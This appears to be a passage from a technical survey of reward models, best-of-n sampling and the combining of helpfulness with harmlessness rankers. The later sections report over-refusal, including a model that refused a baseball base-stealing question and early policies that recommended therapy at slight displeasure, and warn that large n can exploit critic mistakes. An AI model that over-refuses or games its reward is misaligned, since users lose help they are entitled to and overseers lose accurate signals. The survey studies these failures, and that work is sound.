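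The formula uses only the gap between scores. If both scores in the example rise by 5, the gap is still 7.0 − 5.8 = 1.2, so the prediction and the loss don't change. They also stay the same if every answer to one prompt gains 5 and every answer to another loses 3, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a poem that scores 7.0 is better than a tax explanation that scores 2.0. This is harmless in best-of-n, where all candidates answer one prompt. But a developer who discards every training example that scores below 3 may be removing certain kinds of prompts instead of bad answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

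The basic loss doesn't account for ties or degrees of preference, but developers can modify it to handle both. For a tie, they can average the losses for the two possible choices, which is lowest when the scores are equal. For degrees of preference, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", they can multiply the loss by the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses this scaled loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the labels as ordered categories and reports consistent gains across benchmarks.

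### What the model assumes

Bradley and Terry's formula was designed for contests in which each competitor plays many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts a public ranking of 130 chatbots, based on 1.7 million comparisons, with a typical reward model dataset, where each answer appears in only one comparison. One comparison reveals very little about how good an answer is, so the reward model has to learn which features of the text winning answers usually have, and use them to score answers that nobody has compared.

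Scores are always transitive (if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C), but people's choices may not be. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B because it is funnier, two thirds prefer B to C because it is more accurate, and two thirds prefer C to A because it is shorter. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, and the scoring model predicts 50% for every pair. A model that reads both answers together could predict 67% for each pair, but there would still be no overall winner.

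The formula can predict the wrong probabilities even when the scores rank the outputs correctly. If raters prefer A to B 77% of the time and B to C 77% of the time, the two score gaps of 1.2 add up to 2.4, so the model must predict that A beats C 92% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no set of scores will fit all three pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for this kind of failure in their price data. They argue that under Bradley–Terry the prices should follow a logistic distribution, but the actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Bradley–Terry describes how choices would vary if people judged one pair many times, while their distribution combines prices from thousands of different pairs.

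Finally, the formula assumes that everyone's choices depend on the same set of scores, which is false when groups want different things, as with the Pell Grant.

### Four designs

A reward model's simplest output is a single score, but it can also score each quality separately, compare two answers directly, or write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows what each design requires to choose among 16 candidates.

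| Design | Work for 16 candidates | Can the order of answers matter? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 16 readings | No | None |
| Several attribute scores | 16 readings | No | Shows which quality was weak |
| Generative model that compares two answers | 15 comparisons in a knockout, 120 for every pair | Yes | Little or none |
| Generative model that reasons first | The same number of comparisons, each with a written analysis | Yes | A written argument |

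A model that outputs a single score is fast because it reads each candidate once and generates no text. It scores each candidate separately, so the order of the candidates can't affect the scores. But it has to combine all the qualities being judged, including the trade-offs between them, into one number.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. These add almost no computation, because the reward model only needs a few more outputs, and the developer can change the weight of each score without collecting new data. However, raters have to judge every attribute, and somebody still has to choose the weights.

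Models that compare two answers can detect differences that they would miss if they read each answer separately, such as a detail that only one answer includes. The order of the answers can also affect their choice, so Wei and colleagues swapped the two answers half the time during training. Their model first writes criteria for the prompt, such as a plot twist for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks the better answer. On pairs of stories, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with commercial language models acting as judges from 68.8% to 80.7%. Agreement with these judges is only indirect evidence of what readers prefer.

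The best evidence for having a model reason before it gives a verdict comes from storytelling. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. The screenwriters recorded only their choices, so a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, with the order of the continuations swapped the second time. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice and trained their model to imitate them. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs where several commercial models agreed in both orders.

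On 500 further pairs that screenwriters had judged, the finished reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with them 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini and 54.1% for a single-score model of the same size. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the single-score model was hardly better than guessing. It may have had too little training data, whereas the reasoning model could also learn from Gemini's analyses. The result supports using a reasoning model when expert comparisons are scarce, but it doesn't show that a single-score model can't learn taste.

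With much more data, single-score models can do very well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them on 26 million comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.5% on a best-of-n test of helpfulness and harmlessness, while a reasoning reward model four times its size scored 65.9%. Reasoning models did better where a judge could work out the right answer. On difficult coding pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 100% at its highest setting, and the Skywork model scored 78.6%. On pairs that tested knowledge, the Skywork model scored 76.6% and o3-mini scored 67.5%.

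Reasoning also requires a suitable starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a failed attempt to build a generative reward model from an ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters, followed by a switch to a model that already reasoned before answering.

Prompting a small model to act as a judge, without training it on comparisons, works badly. Wang and colleagues asked 13 small models to find the best of four answers, where random choice would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model they tested, averaged 16.2% across four parts of the benchmark when it rated each answer separately, and less when it compared them. It averaged 36.3% when it guessed the prompt from each answer and the researchers scored the guess by the words it shared with the real prompt. After Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on comparisons, it averaged 62.3% on the same four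 parts.

Reasoning can greatly increase the compute a ranker needs, because a generative model writes its analysis one token at a time. Comparing all pairs among 16 candidates in both orders takes 240 analyses. Li and colleagues reduced this to 15 by picking one candidate at random as a reference and comparing all the others with it. But this only sorts the others into better and worse than the reference, so it can't identify the best candidate when several beat the reference.

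A model's written explanation helps a person check its verdict, but may not describe how the model reached it. In the reinforcement learning stage, Li and colleagues rewarded their model only for naming the right winner, so a poor argument for the right story received the same reward as a good one. A developer who wants to rely on the explanations has to test them separately.

### Which pairs to label

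Labels cost money, and labelling a pair whose outcome is already obvious adds little. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proposes a rule for choosing which pairs to label. For each unlabelled pair, the developer estimates the gap between the two outputs' scores and the margin of error on that gap, then labels the pair whose margin exceeds its gap by the most. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 1. The first estimate is less precise, but that pair's winner is already clear, so the rule picks the second pair.

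The paper proves how many labels this can save in a simplified case with d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with large gaps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, spreading labels evenly takes d/ε² labels, while the rule takes d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels.

The researchers trained a single output layer on top of a fixed language model, using comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic and adding 50 labels at a time. They compared the rule with five other ways of choosing pairs, including random choice. They used each resulting reward model to select the best of eight answers, and evaluated the selections with two larger reward models. The rule did better than all five alternatives under both larger models at each of three labelling budgets, although some of the differences were small enough to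 be due to chance. No people judged the selected answers, so the gain could partly reflect preferences that the two larger models share.

On subjective tasks, the rule could also waste labels. The proof assumes that every pair has a true winner. When raters are evenly split over a pair, the gap stays near zero however many the developer asks, and the rule keeps selecting that pair. Mistakes on such pairs matter less, because users lose little if the ranker picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers. Limiting the number of labels per pair would prevent the worst of this waste.

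Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose pairs based on their model's mistakes. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled and searched a large pool for similar pairs to add. They retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, so a correct prediction at 77% confidence brought in two. This directs labels to the kinds of prompts where the model is weak, even if it is confident about them.

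### Human labels and model labels

Language models can label pairs much more cheaply than people, but their labels may be worse. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model trained on a small filtered dataset, then added new pairs and compared ways of checking the labels. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people checked the labels, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models checked them alone. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had labelled increased the gain from their checking by 0.9 points.

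A second experiment suggests that the human raters' advantage came mostly from the procedure they followed. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain rose to 3.2 points under the full procedure, in which raters could use search engines and AI assistants and had to check facts and run code, but still made the final judgement themselves.

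Several of the benchmarks behind these averages test facts, mathematics or code, where looking things up helps. Search helps less in deciding which of two poems is more moving, so for such tasks it may be better to spend the money on raters whose taste the developer wants to match, as Li and colleagues did with screenwriters.

Checking labels by agreement between models is convenient, but if a developer keeps only pairs on which several models choose the same response in both presentation orders, most of the remaining pairs will be easy. The reward model is then trained on few close pairs, although these are common among candidates from a single policy.

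### Curation and volume

More comparisons help if their labels are good. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of data and the size of the model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets of uneven quality. In tests on an earlier collection of 16 million, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their starting model, while adding checked pairs helped throughout. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of the 16 million), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

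Changes to the loss function mattered less. The researchers compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, and the one with the original loss had a higher average score than all the versions with modified losses. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

People could check only a small part of the collection, so after building up about a million pairs with human help, Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered the rest automatically. For one filter, they trained a separate reward model only on labels that people had verified. They kept a pair if this model and either the labelling models or the best current reward model agreed with the original label. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in discarded pairs and trained an experimental model on these as well. It averaged 88.6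 across seven benchmarks, against 85.8 without the swapped pairs, so many of the discarded labels had probably been wrong.

When the goal is subjective, a filter that compares each label with the majority view cannot distinguish a careless choice from an unusual but sincere one. Reversing a sincere label records the opposite of what the person wanted. The reward model may then score higher on benchmarks that favor the majority view but serve people with other tastes less well. Before removing or reversing such labels, a developer can show a sample of them to several new raters. If the new raters also reject the original labels, those labels were probably mistakes, but if they split, the filter is removing real disagreement.

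## Sampling several candidates and choosing one

Best-of-n, the usual way to choose among candidates, has three steps:

1. Sample n answers to the prompt from the policy, each independently of the others.
2. Score every answer with the critic.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-n doesn't require the developer to have access to the policy's parameters. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant built on another company's model. But best-of-n can only return answers that the policy produces. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including at least one, and 64 have a 47% chance.

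### Generating the candidates

The temperature has to be high enough to make the candidates differ and low enough to keep most of them sensible. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, found that the best of 10 to 100 samples from a model trained on human feedback scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The reward model gave those scores, so they don't show that people would have liked those answers best.

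The best temperature depends on n, the number of candidates sampled. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of at least 16 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which varied between questions. An ideal mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of n. Choosing one temperature for each n, a much simpler method, achieved most of the same gain. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best range also varies by model and tends to be higher for models whose training data resemble the task.

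Orly and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the samples was correct, which is equivalent to having a perfect critic. High temperatures are riskier with an imperfect critic, because it might pick any of the extra bad candidates. For a subjective task, the developer should therefore set the temperature by asking people to judge the answers the critic picks.

Duplicates also reduce the value of sampling. If 16 candidates contain only four different ideas, the critic has little more to choose from than it would with four candidates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this and finds one dominant image followed by many rarer ones. It also reports that 20–32% of answer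 pairs with different ideas were above the similarity threshold that the earlier paper took as a sign of convergence.

A filter that deletes similar candidates could therefore delete good alternatives. Removing exact copies is safe and saves scoring time. Prompting the policy for different approaches is another option, since the 2026 paper found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity. But the candidates are then no longer independent samples from one distribution, so the formulas below hold only roughly.

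### Scores, tournaments and ties

A critic that compares two answers at a time needs a tournament to find the best of n. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the current winner with each remaining candidate in turn. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout bracket, or compares every pair to produce a full ranking. It can also repeat each comparison several times and take a majority vote.

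The sequential method and the bracket both take n − 1 comparisons, but the judge's mistakes are more likely to eliminate the best candidate in the sequential method. Suppose there are 16 candidates and the judge picks the best one in 75% of its comparisons. In a bracket, the best candidate has to win four times, so its chance of being chosen is 0.75⁴, or 32%. In the sequential method, it has to win between one and 15 times, depending on its position, and its average chance of being chosen is only 19%.

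Trained reward models rarely produce ties, because their scores have many decimal places, but language models prompted to score answers often do. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. When candidates tie for first place, the choice between them is random.

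Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%. The judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21%, although 500 very easy pairs raised the second figure. Direct comparison was not reliably better for choosing among four answers. When Landesberg had the judge compare all six pairs and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than marking each answer separately, both with a smaller judge and in a pilot with GPT-5. A reasonable compromise is to mark every candidate separately and compare only those that tie for first place.

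### When every candidate is poor

Best-of-n always returns an answer, even if all n are bad, and Bradley–Terry scores don't reveal this because they have no fixed zero. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) solves the problem by letting raters reject all the candidates. Its reward model treats rejection as one more option and fixes that option's score at zero, so raters would probably accept an answer with a positive score. The standard for acceptance can vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate flaws in a casual reply that they wouldn't in medical advice. If every score is negative, the developer can draw more samples, send the prompt to a stronger model or tell the user that no good answer is available.

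### How far selection moves the output

Win rate is the probability that the selected answer beats one fresh sample from the same policy. When the critic's own score decides the winner and there are no ties, this is easy to calculate. The n candidates and the fresh sample make n + 1 answers, and each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample comes first with probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate of best-of-n is

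n/(n + 1)

or 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64.

KL divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the original policy, then average over the answers that best-of-n returns. To calculate it, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All n samples fall below a particular u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

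KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

The formula is exact when scores never tie and the policy never produces the same answer twice, which strictly requires a continuous distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that for real language models it is only an upper limit, although many papers have treated it as exact. It is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long, open-ended answers, but not for answers to "What is the capital of France?" If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because half of the fresh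 samples tie with the chosen answer and a tie counts as half a win.

### What an imperfect critic gains

A win rate of 98% by the critic's own score reveals nothing about whether people would prefer the answer. Suppose that the critic's score s and the true quality q both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then ρs. The winner's expected score is the expected maximum of n standard normal values, so

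expected true gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normals)

For a critic with ρ = 0.5, the true gain is half the gain measured by its scores. It would pick the better of two random candidates two thirds of the time.

| n | Winner's expected score | Expected true gain | True gain per extra sample | Win rate by score | Win rate by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 80% | 65% |
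| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 94% | 74% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.006 | 98% | 81% |

The first three extra samples add 0.17 standard deviations each on average. Between 16 and 64 candidates, each extra sample adds about a thirtieth as much but takes the same compute. Improving the critic can help more than drawing many extra samples. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 at n = 16 brings the total gain to 1.24 standard deviations, more than the original critic achieves with 64 candidates.

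In this model, the share of the possible gain that the critic achieves equals ρ, and Landesberg's results provide a rough test. On a sample of 500 prompts, five judges had correlations with the reference scores of 0.23, 0.27, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.70. They achieved 19%, 24%, 48%, 44% and 69% of the possible gain, respectively, which is close to the model's predictions.

These are correlations among answers to the same prompt. Correlations across a whole dataset are misleading here because a judge can raise them by recognizing that some prompts get worse answers than others, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's marks on the 5,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts.

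Most of Landesberg's candidates came from different models or system prompts. In a pilot where all the candidates for a prompt came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved 2% of the possible gain. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts, but a lower figure is unsurprising because candidates from one policy are usually more alike.

Human comparisons also show much smaller gains than the critic's own score. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI study of a model that answers questions by browsing the web, reports that people preferred best-of-64 to a single answer 68% of the time. In the normal example, this would imply a correlation of a little under 0.3, although disagreement between raters also pulls the 68% towards 50%.

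The normal example assumes that the correlation between the critic's score and true quality is the same among top-scoring candidates as among the others. It may be weaker at the top because answers that the critic overrates collect there. Once n is large, increasing it further can lower the true quality of the chosen answer.

### Choosing the number of candidates

The critic's score can't show which n is best, because the winner's expected score never falls as n grows, whether or not the answers improve. Schweisthal and colleagues instead use past records that contain one answer per prompt and its real outcome, such as whether the user was satisfied. They sample fresh answers to the same prompts and count how many the critic scores below the recorded one. If a recorded answer beats 90% of the fresh samples, best-of-4 would return it about 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times as often as the policy does,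 so its outcome gets a weight of 2.9. One that beats half of them gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates how well best-of-4 would do, and the same fresh samples can be reused for other values of n.

The full method also uses a model that predicts outcomes, which makes the estimates less noisy. A cautious version chooses a larger n only if the data show an improvement with high confidence, and otherwise keeps n = 1. The tests used synthetic data and school mathematics, so performance on matters of taste is still unknown.

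Using the same n for every prompt also wastes samples. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out that some prompts produce a strong candidate after a few samples and others need many. The simplest alternative is to keep sampling until a score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues compared this with best-of-n. If a share w of the policy's answers pass the threshold, the method takes 1/w samples on average, its win rate is 1 − w/2, and its KL divergence is log(1/w). With w = 1/4, it takes four samples on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but its KL divergence is 1.39 instead of 0.64. It is therefore better than best-of-n at raising the score for a given average number of samples, but it strays further from the original policy. It also needs a limit on the number of attempts and scores that are comparable across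 prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide.

Developers can also save computation within a batch by scoring candidates while the policy is still writing them and dropping the weakest, as in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024). With one policy and reward model, this method reached a score that would have required between 16 and 32 GPUs with ordinary best-of-n. It helped less with a policy that wrote short answers, since there were fewer chances to drop candidates. It could also discard a story that starts slowly and ends well.

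### Why best-of-n is hard to beat

Any method that favours high-scoring answers moves the output away from the original policy. This can damage qualities that the critic doesn't measure, so a good method should achieve a high win rate with a small KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) works out the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

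Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both reweight the original distribution. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the answer's rank in the original distribution, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The win rate is the average rank of the returned answers, and the reweighting that maximizes it for a given KL divergence is proportional to e^(cu), where a larger constant c allows more divergence. The two reweightings have similar shapes. Their win rates differ most at n = 2, where best-of-n achieves 66.7% and the optimum for the same KL divergence is about 67.6%.

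The result assumes that the score ranks answers correctly. Theorists disagree about how good best-of-n is when it doesn't. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judged methods by the average true quality of their answers and measured the critic's mistakes by squared error. They proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result unless the original policy gives good answers a high enough probability. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by win rate and measured how often the critic put two typical answers in the wrong order. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. In both analyses, too large an n can do harm.

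Win rate suits a reward model trained on comparisons, but it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses. Average quality is a better standard when some mistakes are much worse than others, even though it is harder to measure.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the last step of best-of-n with a weighted random draw. After scoring the n candidates, it returns candidate i with probability

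e^(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/λ)

where rᵢ is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature for the selection, separate from the one used for sampling. Suppose that three candidates score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8. With λ = 1, their chances are 52%, 32% and 16%. With λ = 0.1, the first candidate wins more than 99% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it becomes a random choice among the candidates, which is the same as using the original policy.

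A developer can therefore reduce the critic's influence gradually without changing n. As n grows, the results approach a target distribution, which is the original distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled to sum to 1. This target has the highest average score possible for its KL divergence from the original, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the same distribution. The paper proves that the remaining divergence from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With n = 16, this limit is less than 0.09 for λ = 0.5 but over 300 for λ = 0.1, which is too high to be informative. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes another way to approximate the target, called best-of-Poisson, which takes the top answer from a random number of samples.

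Soft best-of-n still requires generating n samples, and it sometimes rejects the one that the reward model scores highest. This makes sense when the reward model is unreliable or when users want variety, for example if they ask for several poems in a row. Because reward models use different scales, the developer has to choose λ separately for each one.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A policy that learned to produce best-of-n answers directly would need only one sample per request. Gui and colleagues found that sampling n answers to each of many prompts and training the policy to imitate the winners brought only marginal improvement, partly because this method ignores the other answers.

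Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring answer. In best-of-n, the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst candidates is higher than in the original policy, and they calculated how much higher. The logarithm of the ratio increases on average by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18 for n = 8. One part of the training pushes the policy towards this target. On its own, that part has a loophole: the policy can lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice, this made very long answers more likely. The other part of the training therefore keeps the winner's probability high.

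The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, using eight candidates per prompt. In dialogue, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, close to the 89% that the formula gives for n = 8, with little change in answer length. Other training methods nearly doubled the average length to reach similar win rates. The reward model that judged all these comparisons had also chosen the training examples, so the experiment shows that BoNBoN successfully imitates best-of-n, but not that people preferred its answers.

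*BOND* (2024) also trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution and repeats the process, each time imitating best-of-n of a more recent version of the policy. The paper applies this method to Google's Gemma models. If each round matches best-of-4 exactly, the chance that an answer falls below rank u is u⁴ after one round and (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶ after two. Two rounds are thus equivalent to best-of-16, and three to best-of-64, with a correspondingly greater risk of exploiting the critic's mistakes. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) instead describes keeping best-of-n at answer time and training the policy to do well when it has n attempts.

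### Selecting at answer time or training the policy

The computation needed for selection at answer time grows with the number of requests. With n = 16, a service that handles a million requests has to generate 15 million extra answers and score all 16 million. In rejection sampling for training, as Lambert outlines it, the developer generates and scores candidates once, to select the answers for fine-tuning. With 50,000 prompts and 16 candidates each, that means 800,000 answers, plus the computation for training. Meta sampled only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers too.

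Reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training, so it can find improvements that the original policy would rarely sample, but it requires more tuning. In the WebGPT study, people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the starting model 58% of the time, against 68% for best-of-64 with the same reward model. Using both was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. The paper suggests that having 64 attempts may help, and that the reward model may have been more reliable for best-of-n because most of its training data came from the starting model and from best-of-n. The result is from 2021 and compares a single answer with the best of 64, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally worse. For later versions of Llama 2, Meta used rejection sampling first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

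Best-of-n uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. A reward model that works well for ranking may therefore be a poor choice for training.

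Selection at answer time gives the developer more control than training does. Changing n, replacing the critic or switching selection off takes effect at the next request, while undoing a mistake in training means going back to an earlier version of the policy or training again. Best-of-n also limits the effect of a critic's mistake, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the policy. If the policy produces a certain harmful answer once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million requests, even if the critic gives it the highest possible score. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, since each update can raise the probability of an overrated answer further.

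## Ranking for helpfulness and harmlessness together

Best-of-n needs one score for each candidate, but developers of chat assistants usually want answers to be both helpful and harmless. These goals conflict because a refusal is the safest reply to almost any request and usually the least helpful one. A ranker that scores only harm will choose a refusal whenever the policy produces one, while a ranker that scores only helpfulness will choose the clearest instructions when a user asks how to make a bomb.

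Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is also a mistake. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model OpenAI had trained on human safety ratings that apologized and refused to help when a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by most measures, so a safety score means little without the over-refusal rate.

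### Separate comparisons for each goal

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked a model for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red teaming, and chose the more harmful answer at each turn. For example, they might ask for help planning a bank robbery.

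With their first model, the researchers collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. They collected another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons by showing raters answers chosen with best-of-n. The last batch came from models trained with reinforcement learning and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming ones. A separate test, which did not measure harm, used best-of-n with a reward model for helpfulness alone. Raters' preference for the selected answers rose as the number of samples increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64.

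Reward models trained on only the helpfulness dataset or only the harmlessness dataset did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models had learned preferences that were wrong for the other goal. This is consistent with the helpfulness model favouring answers that did what the user asked and the harmlessness model favouring evasive ones.

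Bai and colleagues warn of another flaw in the red-teaming data. Raters always chose the worse answer, so the conversations kept getting worse and the data rarely showed a really good reply to a harmful request. A flat "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Early in the project, policies trained on these scores recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

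The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future work, they recommended that raters choose the better answer in red teaming as well, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Raters would need clear instructions, because in early trials some got confused when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply. Similarly, a ranker trained only on curt refusals and harmful answers can't learn to recognize a thoughtful refusal among 16 candidates.

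### Four ways to combine the goals

Four systems from 2022 and 2023 use different rules to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one ranking. The models are long out of date, but anyone who builds a ranker still has to choose between rules like these.

Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They suggest that such a model in effect learns to distinguish the two kinds of request and apply the matching standard to each. They varied the training mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, using 42,000 comparisons each time. Larger models did better on both goals at once and were less sensitive to the mixture. They also tried multiplying the loss on harmlessness comparisons by factors of up to 10. At a factor of 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters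 but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

Training a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data is the simplest method to run, since it needs no formula for combining scores. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that policies trained for both goals were significantly more harmless than those trained for helpfulness alone. However, the trade-off between the goals depends on the proportions of the training data, and developers can't determine it by looking at those proportions. To change it, they have to retrain the reward model.

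Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both with scores between 0 and 1. According to *Llama 2*, reinforcement learning used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to lead to unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. If four of 16 candidates are unsafe, a filter with that catch rate will miss 1.8 of them on average, and those may well be the ones that score highest for helpfulness.

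The switch can also produce odd rankings, because it puts scores from two models into one list. Suppose the prompt has no tag, one candidate has a safety score of 0.14, and another is safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.10. The unsafe candidate ranks first because its safety score is higher than the other's helpfulness score. A developer who adapts this rule for best-of-n should rank all candidates below the safety threshold after all those above it.

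On safety comparisons, Meta's safety model matched 64.5% of raters' choices and its helpfulness model matched 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model matched 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Unlike Anthropic's single-goal models, neither fell below chance, probably because each was trained on some of the other's data. Meta had also left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

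The switch has to recognize risky prompts, and Bai and colleagues found that this takes very little harmful data. They measured how far a model's internal activations on a prompt lay from its activations on ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one red-teaming prompt and one ordinary prompt, their best detector rated the red-teaming prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time without having seen any harmful examples, and 94% of the time after seeing ten.

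**A safety threshold, then a quality ranking.** Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a Google dialogue model that first dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

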